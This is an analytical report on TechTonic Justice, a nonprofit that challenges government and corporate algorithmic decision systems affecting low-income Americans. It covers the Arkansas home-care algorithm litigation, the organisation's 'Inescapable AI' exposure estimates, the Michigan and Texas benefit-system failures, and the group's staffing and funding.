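# TechTonic Justice: AI decision systems and low-income people in the United States

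## The Arkansas home-care cases behind the organisation

TechTonic Justice is a US nonprofit that helps low-income people and their advocates fight harmful decisions that governments and companies make with artificial intelligence or simpler algorithms. Kevin De Liban, a former legal aid lawyer in Arkansas, launched it in November 2024. It grew out of two long disputes he litigated over the software Arkansas used to ration home care for disabled and elderly people.

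Medicaid, which paid for that care, is the public health insurance programme for low-income people. The federal government and the states fund it, and the states run it. It matters most to people who need help for years, because Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, pays only for limited rehabilitation stays in a nursing facility, as the Arkansas Center for Health Improvement explains. Medicaid pays for nursing homes and also for home care, which is paid help with tasks such as bathing, eating and getting out of bed. In Arkansas the main home-care programme for adults is ARChoices, and only people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home can join. The state has a financial reason to favour the programme, since the Arkansas Department of Human Services put the average total cost of an ARChoices recipient at about $18,170, against $50,100 for someone in an institution.

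De Liban worked for Legal Aid of Arkansas, a nonprofit law firm that represents low-income people in civil matters without charge. The firm also helped bring the 2018 lawsuit against the state's Medicaid work requirement. In a news article collected by the AI Incident Database, De Liban said that severely disabled people began calling the office "en masse" in 2016, after their hours of help suddenly dropped.

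### From a nurse's judgement to a formula

Until 2013 a state nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help a week the person should get. The department then brought in ArPath, an assessment of more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours. In January 2016 the department gave that decision to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs.

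Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a 2017 handout for recipients, explains how the new system worked. A nurse scored the person on everyday activities, such as turning over in bed or bringing food to the mouth, from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The nurse also recorded diagnoses, treatments and devices such as ventilators. Software then used this information to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. A nurse who thought the number too low could no longer raise it. RUGs was a decision system, meaning software whose output decides or shapes a decision about a person. Such systems range from fixed scoring formulas to machine learning, and RUGs was at the simple end, with rules that filled 16 pages.

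ARChoices allowed the most dependent people up to 81 hours of care a week, but nobody had qualified for that many by September 2016. Two months later, only 158 people were in the group that received 46 hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that most recipients could get fewer than 40 hours unless they met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine. The two programmes that ARChoices replaced had allowed up to 48 hours for older people and 56 for younger ones.

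Bradley Ledgerwood, a man in his thirties with cerebral palsy from the small town of Cash, had been at the upper ceiling. The programme paid his parents for 56 hours of care a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Hope K writes in a blog post, *The People vs Artificial Intelligence*, that this fell to 32 hours, which would be a 43 percent cut. A blog post is weak evidence, but the figure fits what Ledgerwood and six others later told the state courts, that RUGs had cut their hours by 43 percent on average.

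The department did not routinely count the people whose hours fell, but when it reviewed the programme in May 2016, it found that 47 percent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Legal Aid published that figure while suing the department, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arkansas and six other states, also wrote in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022) that almost half of the recipients had lost services. The 43 percent figure is an allegation about seven people with profound disabilities who had reason to sue, so it does not show how much the 4,000 lost. Some recipients gained hours under RUGs, and the department released no data on the size of either the gains or the losses. Of the roughly 100 people who came to Legal Aid in the first year or so, most had previously received 40 hours or more and had lost between 20 and 60 percent.

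The department could say little to defend the hours it attached to each group, and admitted in court documents that it had lost the data on which it had based them. Craig Cloud, who directed the division in charge, and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. There were also plain errors. At the federal trial in 2016, the department's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client. The Markup (2020), a technology news site, reported that the litigation exposed a mistake by the software vendor, which had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy and so had lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

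### The state's reasons

Arkansas had an argument for using some kind of formula. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, describes how states with growing numbers of people to care for have looked for ways to contain costs and distribute the resources they have. Two nurses can also award the same person different numbers of hours. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool to allocate hours.

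In June 2018 George Failla of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, answered an inquiry from the state. He wrote that the agency had approved no alternative to the algorithm and "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban replied that Failla had been responding to a "very short and slanted" letter, that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that before 2016 the state had combined an electronic assessment with nurses' discretion.

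The email is good evidence that by 2018 the state could not simply go back to the old way, but it is a much weaker defence of RUGs. Failla ruled out discretion, but not a better tool than RUGs, whose hours were based on lost data. The state moved to a different tool about half a year later.

### What the courts decided about RUGs

Legal Aid first sued in federal court in May 2016, on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who had been receiving 46 hours of care a week. In July, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. dismissed Ledgerwood's claims because he lacked standing in his circumstances at the time. Marshall barred the department from reducing Jacobs's benefits until the case ended, but declined to stop it from using the assessment tool on everyone else.

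A three-day trial followed in October. Jacobs relied on the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution and the Medicaid Act. Her two main arguments were that the department was not deciding by "ascertainable standards" (roughly, rules that a person could find out and hold it to) and that its letters did not tell people why they were losing hours. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016) the judge ruled for the state on the standards and for Jacobs on the letters. The judge also issued an injunction requiring notices to explain the reduction in plain terms, with specific references to the method and to the person's health. The court later ordered the department to pay $83,787.30 in fees and costs, according to the docket on Justia. Jacobs had died by then, and Legal Aid collected the money on behalf of her estate.

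A judge rejected a challenge to the standards themselves. Better letters helped people contest cuts, but the formula kept producing them, and in January 2017 Legal Aid brought a narrower challenge in state court. Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give public notice of a rule before adopting it. Seven recipients, including Ledgerwood, argued that the department's 2015 notice had included nothing specific about the switch to RUGs.

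Judge Wendell Griffen of the Pulaski County Circuit Court issued a temporary order in February 2017 that protected the seven from reassessment and from cuts under RUGs. The department appealed, and in November the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula* describes the decision as unanimous. The justices had to decide only whether the seven were likely to win and would suffer harm that money could not repair, not whether the rule was invalid. The harms they described included going without food, remaining in soiled clothing and missing treatments, according to a summary by Midpage (2017), a legal research service.

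In his final judgment on 14 May 2018, Griffen ruled that the department had not substantially complied with the notice requirement and could not use RUGs for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly. Within the week the department proposed an emergency rule, which needs no public notice, and the Legislative Council, a panel of lawmakers that meets between sessions, approved it. Griffen suspended the rule, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and on 23 May found the department in contempt of court.

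The department said it now had no lawful way to assess anyone. By June it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 recipients overdue for their annual assessment. By October the backlog had grown to almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue assessments. De Liban replied that nurses could have done the work. Whichever side was to blame, the standoff harmed people who were waiting to join the programme.

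To comply with the judgment, the department then held five public hearings, took comments and adopted a permanent rule, which took effect on 1 October 2018. Griffen lifted the injunction a week later. The Arkansas Supreme Court ended the case with two rulings in April 2019. On 11 April, in the second *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the justices dismissed the department's appeal against the injunction as moot because it was no longer in force. A week later they overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that the emergency rule was a proper way to adopt the algorithm, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in dissent that the department had shown no evidence of an emergency and had not indicated that it had asked federal officials about another method.

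### "Thrown out by a court"

TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* (2025) sums up these years with the words "WE WON". According to the page, a court threw out the algorithm and the Arkansas legislature "told the state to get rid of this algorithmic system".

The first statement is true of the period from May to October 2018, apart from the emergency rule, but it omits why Griffen ruled as he did and what happened next. He stopped the department from using RUGs because the public notice was defective, and he let it resume once it had fixed the defect. None of these rulings held that the formula was irrational or that the hours were too few.

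The statement about the legislature is harder to reconcile with the votes. In September 2018 the House and Senate public health committees recommended against a return to RUGs, in a divided voice vote after recipients had testified, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Days later a subcommittee of the Legislative Council cleared the same rule with no member objecting, although its chairman said that legislators had taken note of the testimony, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. In December the Council approved new rules, written by the department, that replaced RUGs with another method. Mark White, a deputy director at the department, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018) that the change would give the department more flexibility to fit services to each person. Legislators may well have pushed for this in the hearings, but their formal role was to approve what the department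 proposed, which in September was RUGs itself.

Arkansas stopped using RUGs for new decisions when the replacement began in January 2019. No court order ended the system, but the campaign deserves a good share of the credit because three years of lawsuits, testimony and press coverage had made the system hard to defend.

### ARIA and the suit against individual officials

The replacement was the Arkansas Independent Assessment, or ARIA. Nurses from Optum, a private company, visited recipients and asked them questions, and an algorithm used the answers to place each person in a tier that determined eligibility. De Liban expected the daily limit to rise from about five and a half hours to about six and a half. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, White had assured legislators in December that everyone then eligible for ARChoices would stay eligible.

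That assurance did not hold. TechTonic Justice's page on the years 2019 to 2023, also called *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, reports that the new system found 30 percent of people on the programme ineligible. The Arkansas Senate's *DHS to Review Denials of Assisted Living Services*, from the summer of 2019, gives a similar figure, 31 percent, but only for the ARChoices recipients assessed so far that year. The department was also reviewing 551 of the denials, and people who had appealed could choose a new assessment instead, so the share who lost their care permanently was probably lower.

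Legislators looked into ARIA several times in 2019. The department told them it was changing the tool and had encouraged Optum's nurses to consider their own observations, which restored a little of the judgement the state had removed in 2016. It also told Optum it would fine the company more than $200,000 for missed deadlines, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). *ARChoices Update* (2020), a bulletin for advocates, complained that nobody had validated the tool and said it was unclear whether the legislature had any serious chance of forcing the department to drop Optum.

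De Liban's next lawsuit challenged how the state carried out the algorithm's results rather than the algorithm itself. Medicaid rules require a state to give people at least ten days' notice before it reduces or ends a benefit, and to continue the benefit until a hearing if they appeal in time. Ginger Elder, Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore had each received 30 to 33 hours of care a week. After ARIA, the department reduced Dearmore's and Taylor's hours and ended Elder's. All three requested hearings and asked for their care to continue in the meantime, but the department cut them off anyway. Dearmore and Taylor went without services for about three months and Elder for about two. The department admitted this but called it a mistake. The plaintiffs said it was a practice, and that at least 30 other people who appealed in time had kept their benefits only after a lawyer intervened.

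The obstacle in such cases is immunity, because a person generally cannot sue a state in federal court. An exception named after the 1908 case *Ex parte Young* allows a suit against state officials to stop an ongoing violation of federal law, but not to recover money for past harm. Officials can be personally liable for damages, but qualified immunity protects them unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Legal Aid sued the officials both to stop the violation and for personal damages.

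In December 2022 the Eighth Circuit let the whole suit go forward. The state reassessed recipients every year and, according to the complaint, had no plans to change its methods, so the harm was likely to recur and counted as ongoing. The judges also held that the right to adequate notice was clearly established, relying on the 2016 judgment on letters in *Jacobs*. That judgment had seemed the less important half of a split decision, but it now helped expose officials to personal liability.

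This ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so the judges took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. They added that the officials might still prove their immunity later, but the case ended before that point. TechTonic Justice reports that the state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix the appeals process, explain cuts better and keep track of key statistics. The organisation is the only source for the sum. At least one of the changes seems to have started earlier, since a rule notice from the Arkansas Department of Human Services, with costs for the fiscal years 2022 and 2023, already provided for benefits to continue automatically during an appeal unless the recipient opted out. The settlement terms that the organisation lists do not include ending ARIA.

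### After *Filyaw v. Corsi*

A later case from Nebraska has limited the kind of suit that *Elder* allowed. In April 2024 the state told Gillian Filyaw that her Medicaid coverage would end because her income exceeded the standards. She alleged that it gave no further explanation. She did not appeal, and her coverage ended on 1 May. In June she sued on behalf of herself and a proposed class, saying that about 22,000 others had received the same kind of notice. She asked the court to restore her coverage until the state sent a notice that met constitutional requirements.

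The Eighth Circuit ruled against her by two votes to one in *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2025). Judge Lavenski Smith, who had also written *Elder*, reasoned that the only alleged violation was the sending of a defective letter, a single past act, and that her continuing lack of insurance was an effect of it. The *Elder* plaintiffs had appealed, had regained their benefits and faced another assessment under the same system, whereas Filyaw would have to requalify, enrol, earn too much again and receive the same notice before the harm could recur.

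Chief Judge Steven Colloton's dissent addresses the weak point in the majority's reasoning. The majority said that Filyaw could have had a hearing, as her notice explained. But her whole claim was that the notice was inadequate, and at this stage the court had to assume she was right. Colloton argued that the violation continues as long as the state withholds the benefit without proper process, and he cited decisions from other appeals courts that reasoned the same way. His dissent seems to better reflect the problem recipients face, since those who cannot understand a letter are also least likely to appeal within ten days.

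Filyaw asked the US Supreme Court to decide the question in *Filyaw v. Corsi*, but on 20 January 2026 the Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, 2026). The refusal sets no national precedent, but it leaves the ruling in force in Arkansas, Nebraska and the other states of the circuit. If a decision system cut off someone's benefit in those states and they did not appeal, they will now struggle to get a federal court to restore it, however poor the notice was. Someone who appealed and is still enrolled can rely on *Elder*. *Filyaw* concerned suits against officials in their official capacity, so it does not rule out claims for damages against them personally. It also does not affect challenges under state law, like the one that stopped RUGs in 2018.

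Courts elsewhere may rule differently. A trial judge in Florida sided with a class of nearly 500,000 people who had received unclear notices, and barred the state from ending Medicaid coverage because of income until it could explain its decisions properly. The Eleventh Circuit was due to hear argument in the state's appeal on 12 August 2026, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Medicaid notice battle heads to federal appeals court*.

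## How the report "Inescapable AI" reaches 92 million people

The Arkansas cases concerned several thousand people in one state. In November 2024, the month it launched, TechTonic Justice published *Inescapable AI*, a report in which De Liban tries to count the people nationwide who face similar systems. Its central claim is that AI decides some basic aspect of life for "essentially all 92 million low-income people" in the US states. Low-income means having an income below twice the federal poverty line, or roughly $30,000 a year for someone living alone in 2024.

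### What counts as AI

De Liban deliberately defines AI broadly. In the executive summary of *Inescapable AI*, he treats chatbots and image generators as the latest products of decades of automation. He objects to AI "of any level of technical sophistication" becoming an accepted way to make key decisions about marginalised people. His definition therefore includes RUGs, even though it was a fixed formula, and a program that compares a Medicaid applicant's income with a wage database.

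The report has good reason to define AI broadly. Someone who loses 20 hours of home care a week is harmed just as much if the software is simple, and a narrow definition would exclude some of the best-documented harm. But many readers will take "AI" to mean machine learning, and the 92 million is not a count of people whose lives machine learning affects.

Policymakers also disagree about whether AI includes rules-based algorithms. The Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which advises Congress, interviewed states, insurers, software vendors, healthcare providers and patient advocates for *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026). Advocates for patients and providers wanted the definition to include these algorithms so that regulators would not overlook their risks. Interviewees from every group also wanted to distinguish them from machine learning, because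 inconsistent definitions could lead states to overregulate basic tools or underregulate riskier ones. State laws on insurers' use of these tools cover both AI and rules-based algorithms in California, Illinois and Texas, but only AI in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska.

### The count

De Liban counts low-income people as exposed if they are in a programme or practice in which someone uses AI. In Medicaid, people can be exposed when a state uses AI to check their eligibility or set their hours of home care, or when a private insurer that runs the programme for the state uses AI to handle prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get before a treatment is covered.

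The eligibility check alone reaches almost everyone in Medicaid. Federal law requires states to verify eligibility with electronic data as far as practicable and to review each person at least every 12 months, according to *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). The National Health Law Program and two other nonprofits filed the complaint with the Federal Trade Commission against Deloitte, which supplies Medicaid eligibility software to at least 20 states.

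| Area | Low-income people exposed | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 73 million | Eligibility, home care, prior authorization |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 42 million | Eligibility, fraud detection |
| Housing | 39.8 million | Background screening of tenants |
| Employment | 32.4 million | Hiring, monitoring, setting of gig workers' pay |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 million | Prior authorization |
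| Medicare Advantage (private plans within Medicare) | 16.5 million | Prior authorization |
| Schools | 13.25 million | Predictions of dropping out or crime |
| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 million | Eligibility, enforcement of asset limits |
| Language services | 5 million | Machine translation in offices, hospitals and courts |
| Domestic violence | 2 million | Police assessments of risk |
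| Unemployment insurance | 1.1 million | Eligibility, identity checks, fraud detection |
| Child welfare | 72,000 | Predictions of neglect |

Several of these figures are minimums. The housing figure, for example, leaves out people affected only by rent-setting algorithms or surveillance. Other figures may include too many people. The employment figure counts low-wage workers, and a low-wage worker with a well-paid spouse may live above the income line. The Social Security figure includes people affected by "current or planned" uses, so some were not yet subject to the technology.

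The twelve figures add up to about 266 million, nearly three times the number of low-income people, so the average person would be in almost three categories. That is plausible for someone who rents, works and receives both Medicaid and food assistance. The three kinds of health insurance add up to about 120 million, 28 million more than the low-income population. The true excess must be larger, since some low-income people have no insurance. Some people have both Medicaid and a Medicare Advantage plan, and others change insurance during a year. Medicaid also covers some people above the low-income line, because some states admit children and pregnant women with higher household incomes.

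The key findings give no total that counts each person only once, so the sum of the categories cannot establish that "essentially all" low-income people are exposed. Starting with the largest category is a better test. If all 73 million people in the Medicaid figure were low-income, they would make up 79 percent of the 92 million, and the other eleven categories would need to reach only 19 million more. Those categories include tens of millions of people in private insurance, rented housing and low-wage work, so they probably reach most of the remaining 19 million. A retired homeowner in traditional Medicare who receives no other benefits might fall outside every category, but few low-income people fit that description. The headline is believable as a statement about exposure if one accepts the broad definition and assumes that everyone in a listed programme is subject to its software.

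### From exposure to harm

The count of exposed people includes those whom a system helped. A woman whose Medicaid is renewed by software because state wage records show that she still qualifies counts the same as a man whose home care was cut by software. De Liban acknowledges that the decisions "may not be universally negative", but the key findings follow each figure with a list of harms introduced by "As a result", without estimating how many of the exposed people suffered them.

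De Liban answers that software changes the scale and speed of mistakes. A biased or careless official can harm only the people they deal with, but one faulty system can harm thousands before anyone stops it. The executive summary gives three examples: the cuts to 4,000 people's home care in Arkansas, 40,000 false accusations of unemployment fraud in Michigan, and the potential loss of health insurance for 4 million people in Texas. De Liban writes that most of the harm in each case came within months of the system going live.

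The Deloitte complaint contains stronger evidence for this argument than some of those examples. It cites a 2023 letter from federal officials identifying dozens of states whose systems made the same error when renewing Medicaid automatically. The software checked whether the household as a whole qualified instead of checking each person in it, so a child who still qualified could miss automatic renewal because a parent did not qualify.

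### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties, often without human involvement. The agency later reviewed the cases that people had not appealed. According to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that MiDAS had started and an investigator had then handled.

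That makes about 44,000 reversed findings, or 70 percent of the total. Some people had more than one case, and the agency counted 49,910 people in all. If the reversals were spread evenly, they affected roughly 32,000 to 35,000 people, so De Liban's 40,000 is probably a little high, though of the right order of magnitude. The figure may come from an interim announcement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which described a review of roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. But those people were only under review, and the agency later confirmed many of the findings.

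Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, repeats the 40,000 figure and an error rate of 93 percent. That rate comes from an early review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the completed review supersedes it.

"Falsely accused" is accurate, but the agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have received, without intending to commit fraud. The software was also not the only cause. In the interim figures, which covered cases where staff had played some part, 72 percent of the reversals involved the agency's practice of averaging a person's earnings over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore seem to have been paid while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed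 the practice. Staff had also let these findings through, which suggests that adding a person to the process does little good if that person applies the same bad rule.

In one case described in court records, the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. It took his tax refund the following June, although he had protested in time. In September 2015 it declared its decisions "null and void" and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that he and others could seek damages from the state for due process violations. The ruling allowed such a claim to proceed but did not determine how many of the agency's accusations were false.

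The State of Michigan (2022) then announced a $20 million settlement. Carr puts the settled class at about 3,000 people, but this doesn't measure how many the system harmed, because an earlier ruling had limited the class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Carr also describes people who lost homes or went bankrupt after the accusations, losses that a later refund could not undo.

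The Michigan case supports De Liban's point about scale more than the one about speed. The system ran for 22 months, and Bauserman's notices arrived in the fifteenth month.

### Texas and the end of pandemic coverage

The Texas example is harder to attribute to software. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states kept people on Medicaid without annual reviews in return for extra federal money. When that arrangement ended in April 2023, Texas had to review the eligibility of around six million people. It used the Texas Integrated Eligibility Redesign System (TIERS), which Deloitte maintains.

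According to the complaint, TIERS first compares a person's existing record with electronic data and renews the coverage if the information is sufficient. Otherwise it produces a renewal packet, which the state mails. If the person does not return the form within 30 days, TIERS denies eligibility without any action by a caseworker. A family that never received the packet, or did not understand it, can lose its insurance even though it still qualifies.

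De Liban's 4 million is a reasonable figure for the number of people at risk. ProPublica and the Texas Tribune found that the state began reviewing about 4.6 million cases in the first six months. More than 2 million people lost coverage, nearly 1.4 million of them for reasons such as a missing or incorrect form. Many of those 1.4 million may have been ineligible anyway, so that figure is not a count of mistakes either.

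Texas admitted to wrongly removing 95,000 people, fewer than 5 percent of those who lost coverage. Federal officials had blamed "systems issues" for around 100,000 improper removals and required the state to reinstate those people, according to *HHSC whistleblowers on Medicaid, SNAP delays*, a news report reposted on the website TDMR. The true number is probably higher, because an agency can admit only the errors it has found. Advocates allege in the complaint that faults in TIERS injured hundreds of thousands of people, but this is not a finding. The Texas HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit results of Medicaid eligibility determinations system* offers little help because it examined selected elements such as citizenship, residency and whether enrollees had died, which are not the usual reasons people lose coverage over paperwork.

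Much of the damage came from officials' choices. Federal guidance advised states to review no more than 11 percent of their caseload a month, but Texas started with 17 percent. It also declined to make fuller use of automatic renewals and made nearly everyone resubmit documents. More automation at that step would have kept more eligible people insured. TIERS was in use long before 2023, so the harm followed a change in how the state used the system, not its launch. This may be a more useful warning, since software that has run for years without drawing attention can do great damage when officials use it for a new task.

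### How far insurers automate Medicaid approvals

Prior authorization accounts for all of the private insurance and Medicare Advantage figures and part of the Medicaid figure, so it is a good test of the assumption behind the count. De Liban assumes that people are exposed to AI if their insurers use it for prior authorization, and lists denials of necessary treatment as the result.

MACPAC found that every state and insurer that answered its questions about Medicaid used some automation, most often rules-based algorithms that apply clinical criteria. AI in the narrower sense was still at an early stage. Much of the software sorted requests, extracted information from records or turned faxes into searchable documents, and only some interviewees let it make decisions.

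Those who did said automation could approve a request or pass it to a clinician, but never refuse one on medical grounds. One state's system automatically rejected requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form. If these accounts are right, automation most often affects Medicaid patients directly by speeding up approvals.

However, these accounts come from the states and companies that run the systems, and few people can check them. No state that MACPAC interviewed routinely monitored how its insurers used automation, and there are no data on how automation affects denials in Medicaid. A human reviewer may also approve whatever the software suggests. One patient advocate told MACPAC about a coding error in a state's algorithm that had led to denials for large numbers of people. In Medicare Advantage, a Senate investigation found that one insurer's denial rate for care after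 a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was introducing automation. The timing suggests that automation contributed to the rise but does not prove it. MACPAC recommended that federal officials require a qualified person to make every medical denial, and that states make insurers disclose their use of automation.

Private insurers report a similar gap between approvals and denials. Of the companies selling individual health insurance, 68 percent were using or exploring AI or machine learning to approve prior authorizations, but only 12 percent to deny them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Nearly a third reported no such use for approvals, so it is unsafe to count everyone with private insurance as exposed. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*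 reports that many insurers do not document their models' accuracy or test them for bias, so the lower figure for denials is only partly reassuring.

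## How the organisation works and who funds it

De Liban launched TechTonic Justice on 19 November 2024, after more than 12 years at Legal Aid of Arkansas. It is based in Los Angeles and offers help nationwide, with an emphasis on the South and the West Coast, according to its profile on the job site Idealist. In a 2026 interview with Rising Up With Sonali, a programme about social justice movements, De Liban said he first encountered decision-making software in home care, and then in other public benefits, housing, employment and schools. He said that "no societal resources" were going into fighting it from the ground up.

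That overstates the case, because De Liban had already helped start one such effort. In 2022 he and colleagues from the National Health Law Program and Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, founded the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, according to TechTonic Justice's *Kevin De Liban*. The hub brings lawyers and technologists together to fight harmful technology in public benefits. It is two years older than TechTonic Justice and has a narrower subject, which would exclude, for example, a tenant whom a landlord rejected because of a screening score.

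### From an unexplained denial to a campaign

TechTonic Justice works mainly through other organisations. Legal aid offices, social service providers and community groups already meet people whom decision systems harm, but may not realise that software contributed to the harm. TechTonic Justice wants these organisations to be able to "identify, investigate, and resist" it.

TechTonic Justice trains legal aid staff in how AI decision systems work and where to expect them, because officials, landlords and employers seldom announce that they use one. If several clients' benefits have stopped and their letters give no usable reason, a legal aid lawyer first has to find out whether such a system was involved. TechTonic Justice also offers a guide for the people affected, *Tips for Identifying AI Use*, which its *Resources* describes as help with working out whether AI is in use and what to do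 about it.

Advocates then investigate. They cannot tell from one client's letter how a system treats everyone else, so they need records from the agency and accounts from other people. In *Staff Attorney (California)*, a job advertisement with a February 2026 deadline, TechTonic Justice looked for a lawyer who had gathered facts through freedom of information laws, community relationships and outreach.

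Advocates then choose how to fight. TechTonic Justice can advise them on strategy, help with litigation or do supporting legal work. Organisers bring affected people together, and others work on public education and with the press. De Liban used the same combination against RUGs.

TechTonic Justice describes its model without a worked case, so the Arkansas campaign is still the best illustration of it. But De Liban ran that campaign from a legal aid office, with clients of his own. TechTonic Justice has to help lawyers elsewhere, who have heavy caseloads, do the same. Their clients' interests can also conflict with a larger campaign, and the organisation wanted applicants for the California post to understand this. If a state offers to restore one woman's home care, she should usually accept, even though her case might have exposed a fault that affects thousands of others.

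Organising may be harder still. TechTonic Justice's *Arkansas State Organizing Director* (2026) warned applicants that the work "may be slow, iterative, and experimental", because people often do not connect AI with what has happened to them. The new director would look for the harms most likely to move people to act. That makes sense for building a campaign, but those harms may not be the most common. For example, a sudden loss of home care is much easier to organise around than a score that a job applicant never sees.

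### The guide for organisations considering AI

TechTonic Justice also tries to stop harmful systems before anyone buys them. Its *Decision Guide for Considering AI Use*, published in August 2025, is for nonprofits and government agencies whose boards, elected officials, vendors or funders are pressing them to adopt AI. The guide starts with what the nonprofit or agency wants to achieve for the people it serves and whether AI is a legitimate way to do it. TechTonic Justice rejects four uses outright: cutting public benefits, accusing low-income people of fraud, deciding who is eligible for services, and delivering sensitive medical or legal information.

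For other uses, the guide sets out what a buyer should establish in advance:

- whether the seller's earlier projects worked, and whether anyone can verify that independently
- where the data came from, and whether the buyer has full access to the criteria the system applies
- whether the buyer's own staff understand the technology well enough to question the seller
- whether the contract defines failure and lets the buyer demand changes, disclose the criteria or sue
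- whether the expected savings would survive the cost of overseeing the system and handling complaints and appeals
- whether staff could still do the same job without the system

Arkansas would have done badly on this list with RUGs, which its own officials could not explain and had no substitute for.

Staff and the people affected should also have a formal role, including the chance to "decide whether to support the AI use or not". TechTonic Justice does not explain what should happen if they oppose it, so an agency could consult them and go ahead anyway. The last question concerns harms outside the organisation, such as poor conditions for data workers abroad and the electricity and water that data centres use.

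The ban on using AI to decide eligibility is too broad. The guide does not define AI, but under the definition in *Inescapable AI* the ban would cover the automatic renewals that keep eligible people on Medicaid. A ban on automatic denials would still allow these renewals.

TechTonic Justice also writes that "current evidence" shows AI often fails to make workplaces more efficient, but cites none. AI systems have improved a great deal since August 2025, so an agency using the guide now would need newer evidence about its particular task. The guide's questions about contracts, oversight and fallback arrangements are less dated, because they apply however capable the software is.

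### Staff and growth

TechTonic Justice was advertising for an experienced community organiser by early February 2025. In its spring 2026 job advertisement, *Chief of Staff*, the organisation said that it had 10 people and that the new post would be the eleventh, and the tenth added in roughly a year. De Liban was therefore probably still working more or less alone in the spring of 2025.

By February 2026 the legal department had three lawyers and was looking for a fourth, in California. The organisation was also recruiting directors to lead its organising in Arkansas and California, the two states it had chosen for more intensive work.

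California has new regulations under its consumer privacy law and its law against discrimination in employment and housing. The California lawyer's duties include finding ways for low-income people to use these regulations to challenge AI-based decisions. In Arkansas, *Filyaw v. Corsi* has made it harder for people who lost benefits to get help from a federal court, so state law and organising probably matter more there.

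The work in California was slow to start. TechTonic Justice had planned to hire the organising director alongside the lawyer, who was due to begin in April or May 2026. But it was still inviting applications for the director's job in June and July, with start dates as late as August, according to its *California State Organizing Director*.

De Liban is the organisation's president. Clarence Okoh is its senior attorney for civil rights and technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *Clarence Okoh*. Okoh previously led a successful campaign with community partners in Pasco County, Florida, against a school-based predictive policing programme, and co-founded a national network that opposes using technology to criminalise students. Okoh's work gives the organisation experience beyond public benefits, in an area that *Inescapable AI* covers. The staff also includes an operations director and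 a national organising director.

De Liban's record is a large part of what the organisation offers funders and partners, but the organisation overstates one item in it. His biography and the chief of staff advertisement both credit him with "overcoming qualified immunity to hold state officials personally liable", but the state settled *Elder v. Gillespie* before any court found the officials liable.

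### Grants, budget and governance

The Ford Foundation approved the first grant in August 2024, before the launch. It gave $300,000 in core support (money for general running costs) for July 2024 to June 2025. Ford Foundation's *Core support for TechTonic Justice to address the impact of artificial intelligence* (2024) names Social Good Fund, Inc. as the grantee, so Social Good Fund was probably the project's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts grants on behalf of a new project. TechTonic Justice has since incorporated in California, but anyone tracing its early finances would also need to check Social Good Fund's accounts.

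The second grant was $100,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, to help low-income communities and their advocates influence decisions about AI. The grant list in the foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) shows that this was among the smallest in a year when the foundation gave $73.5 million. Most of the foundation's grants promote the use of data and AI. One, also for $100,000, paid the Social Science Research Council to test whether machine learning could predict violence between intimate partners. De Liban's launch report treats police risk assessments in domestic violence cases as a source of harm, so in the same year the foundation funded both research into such predictions and a critic of them.

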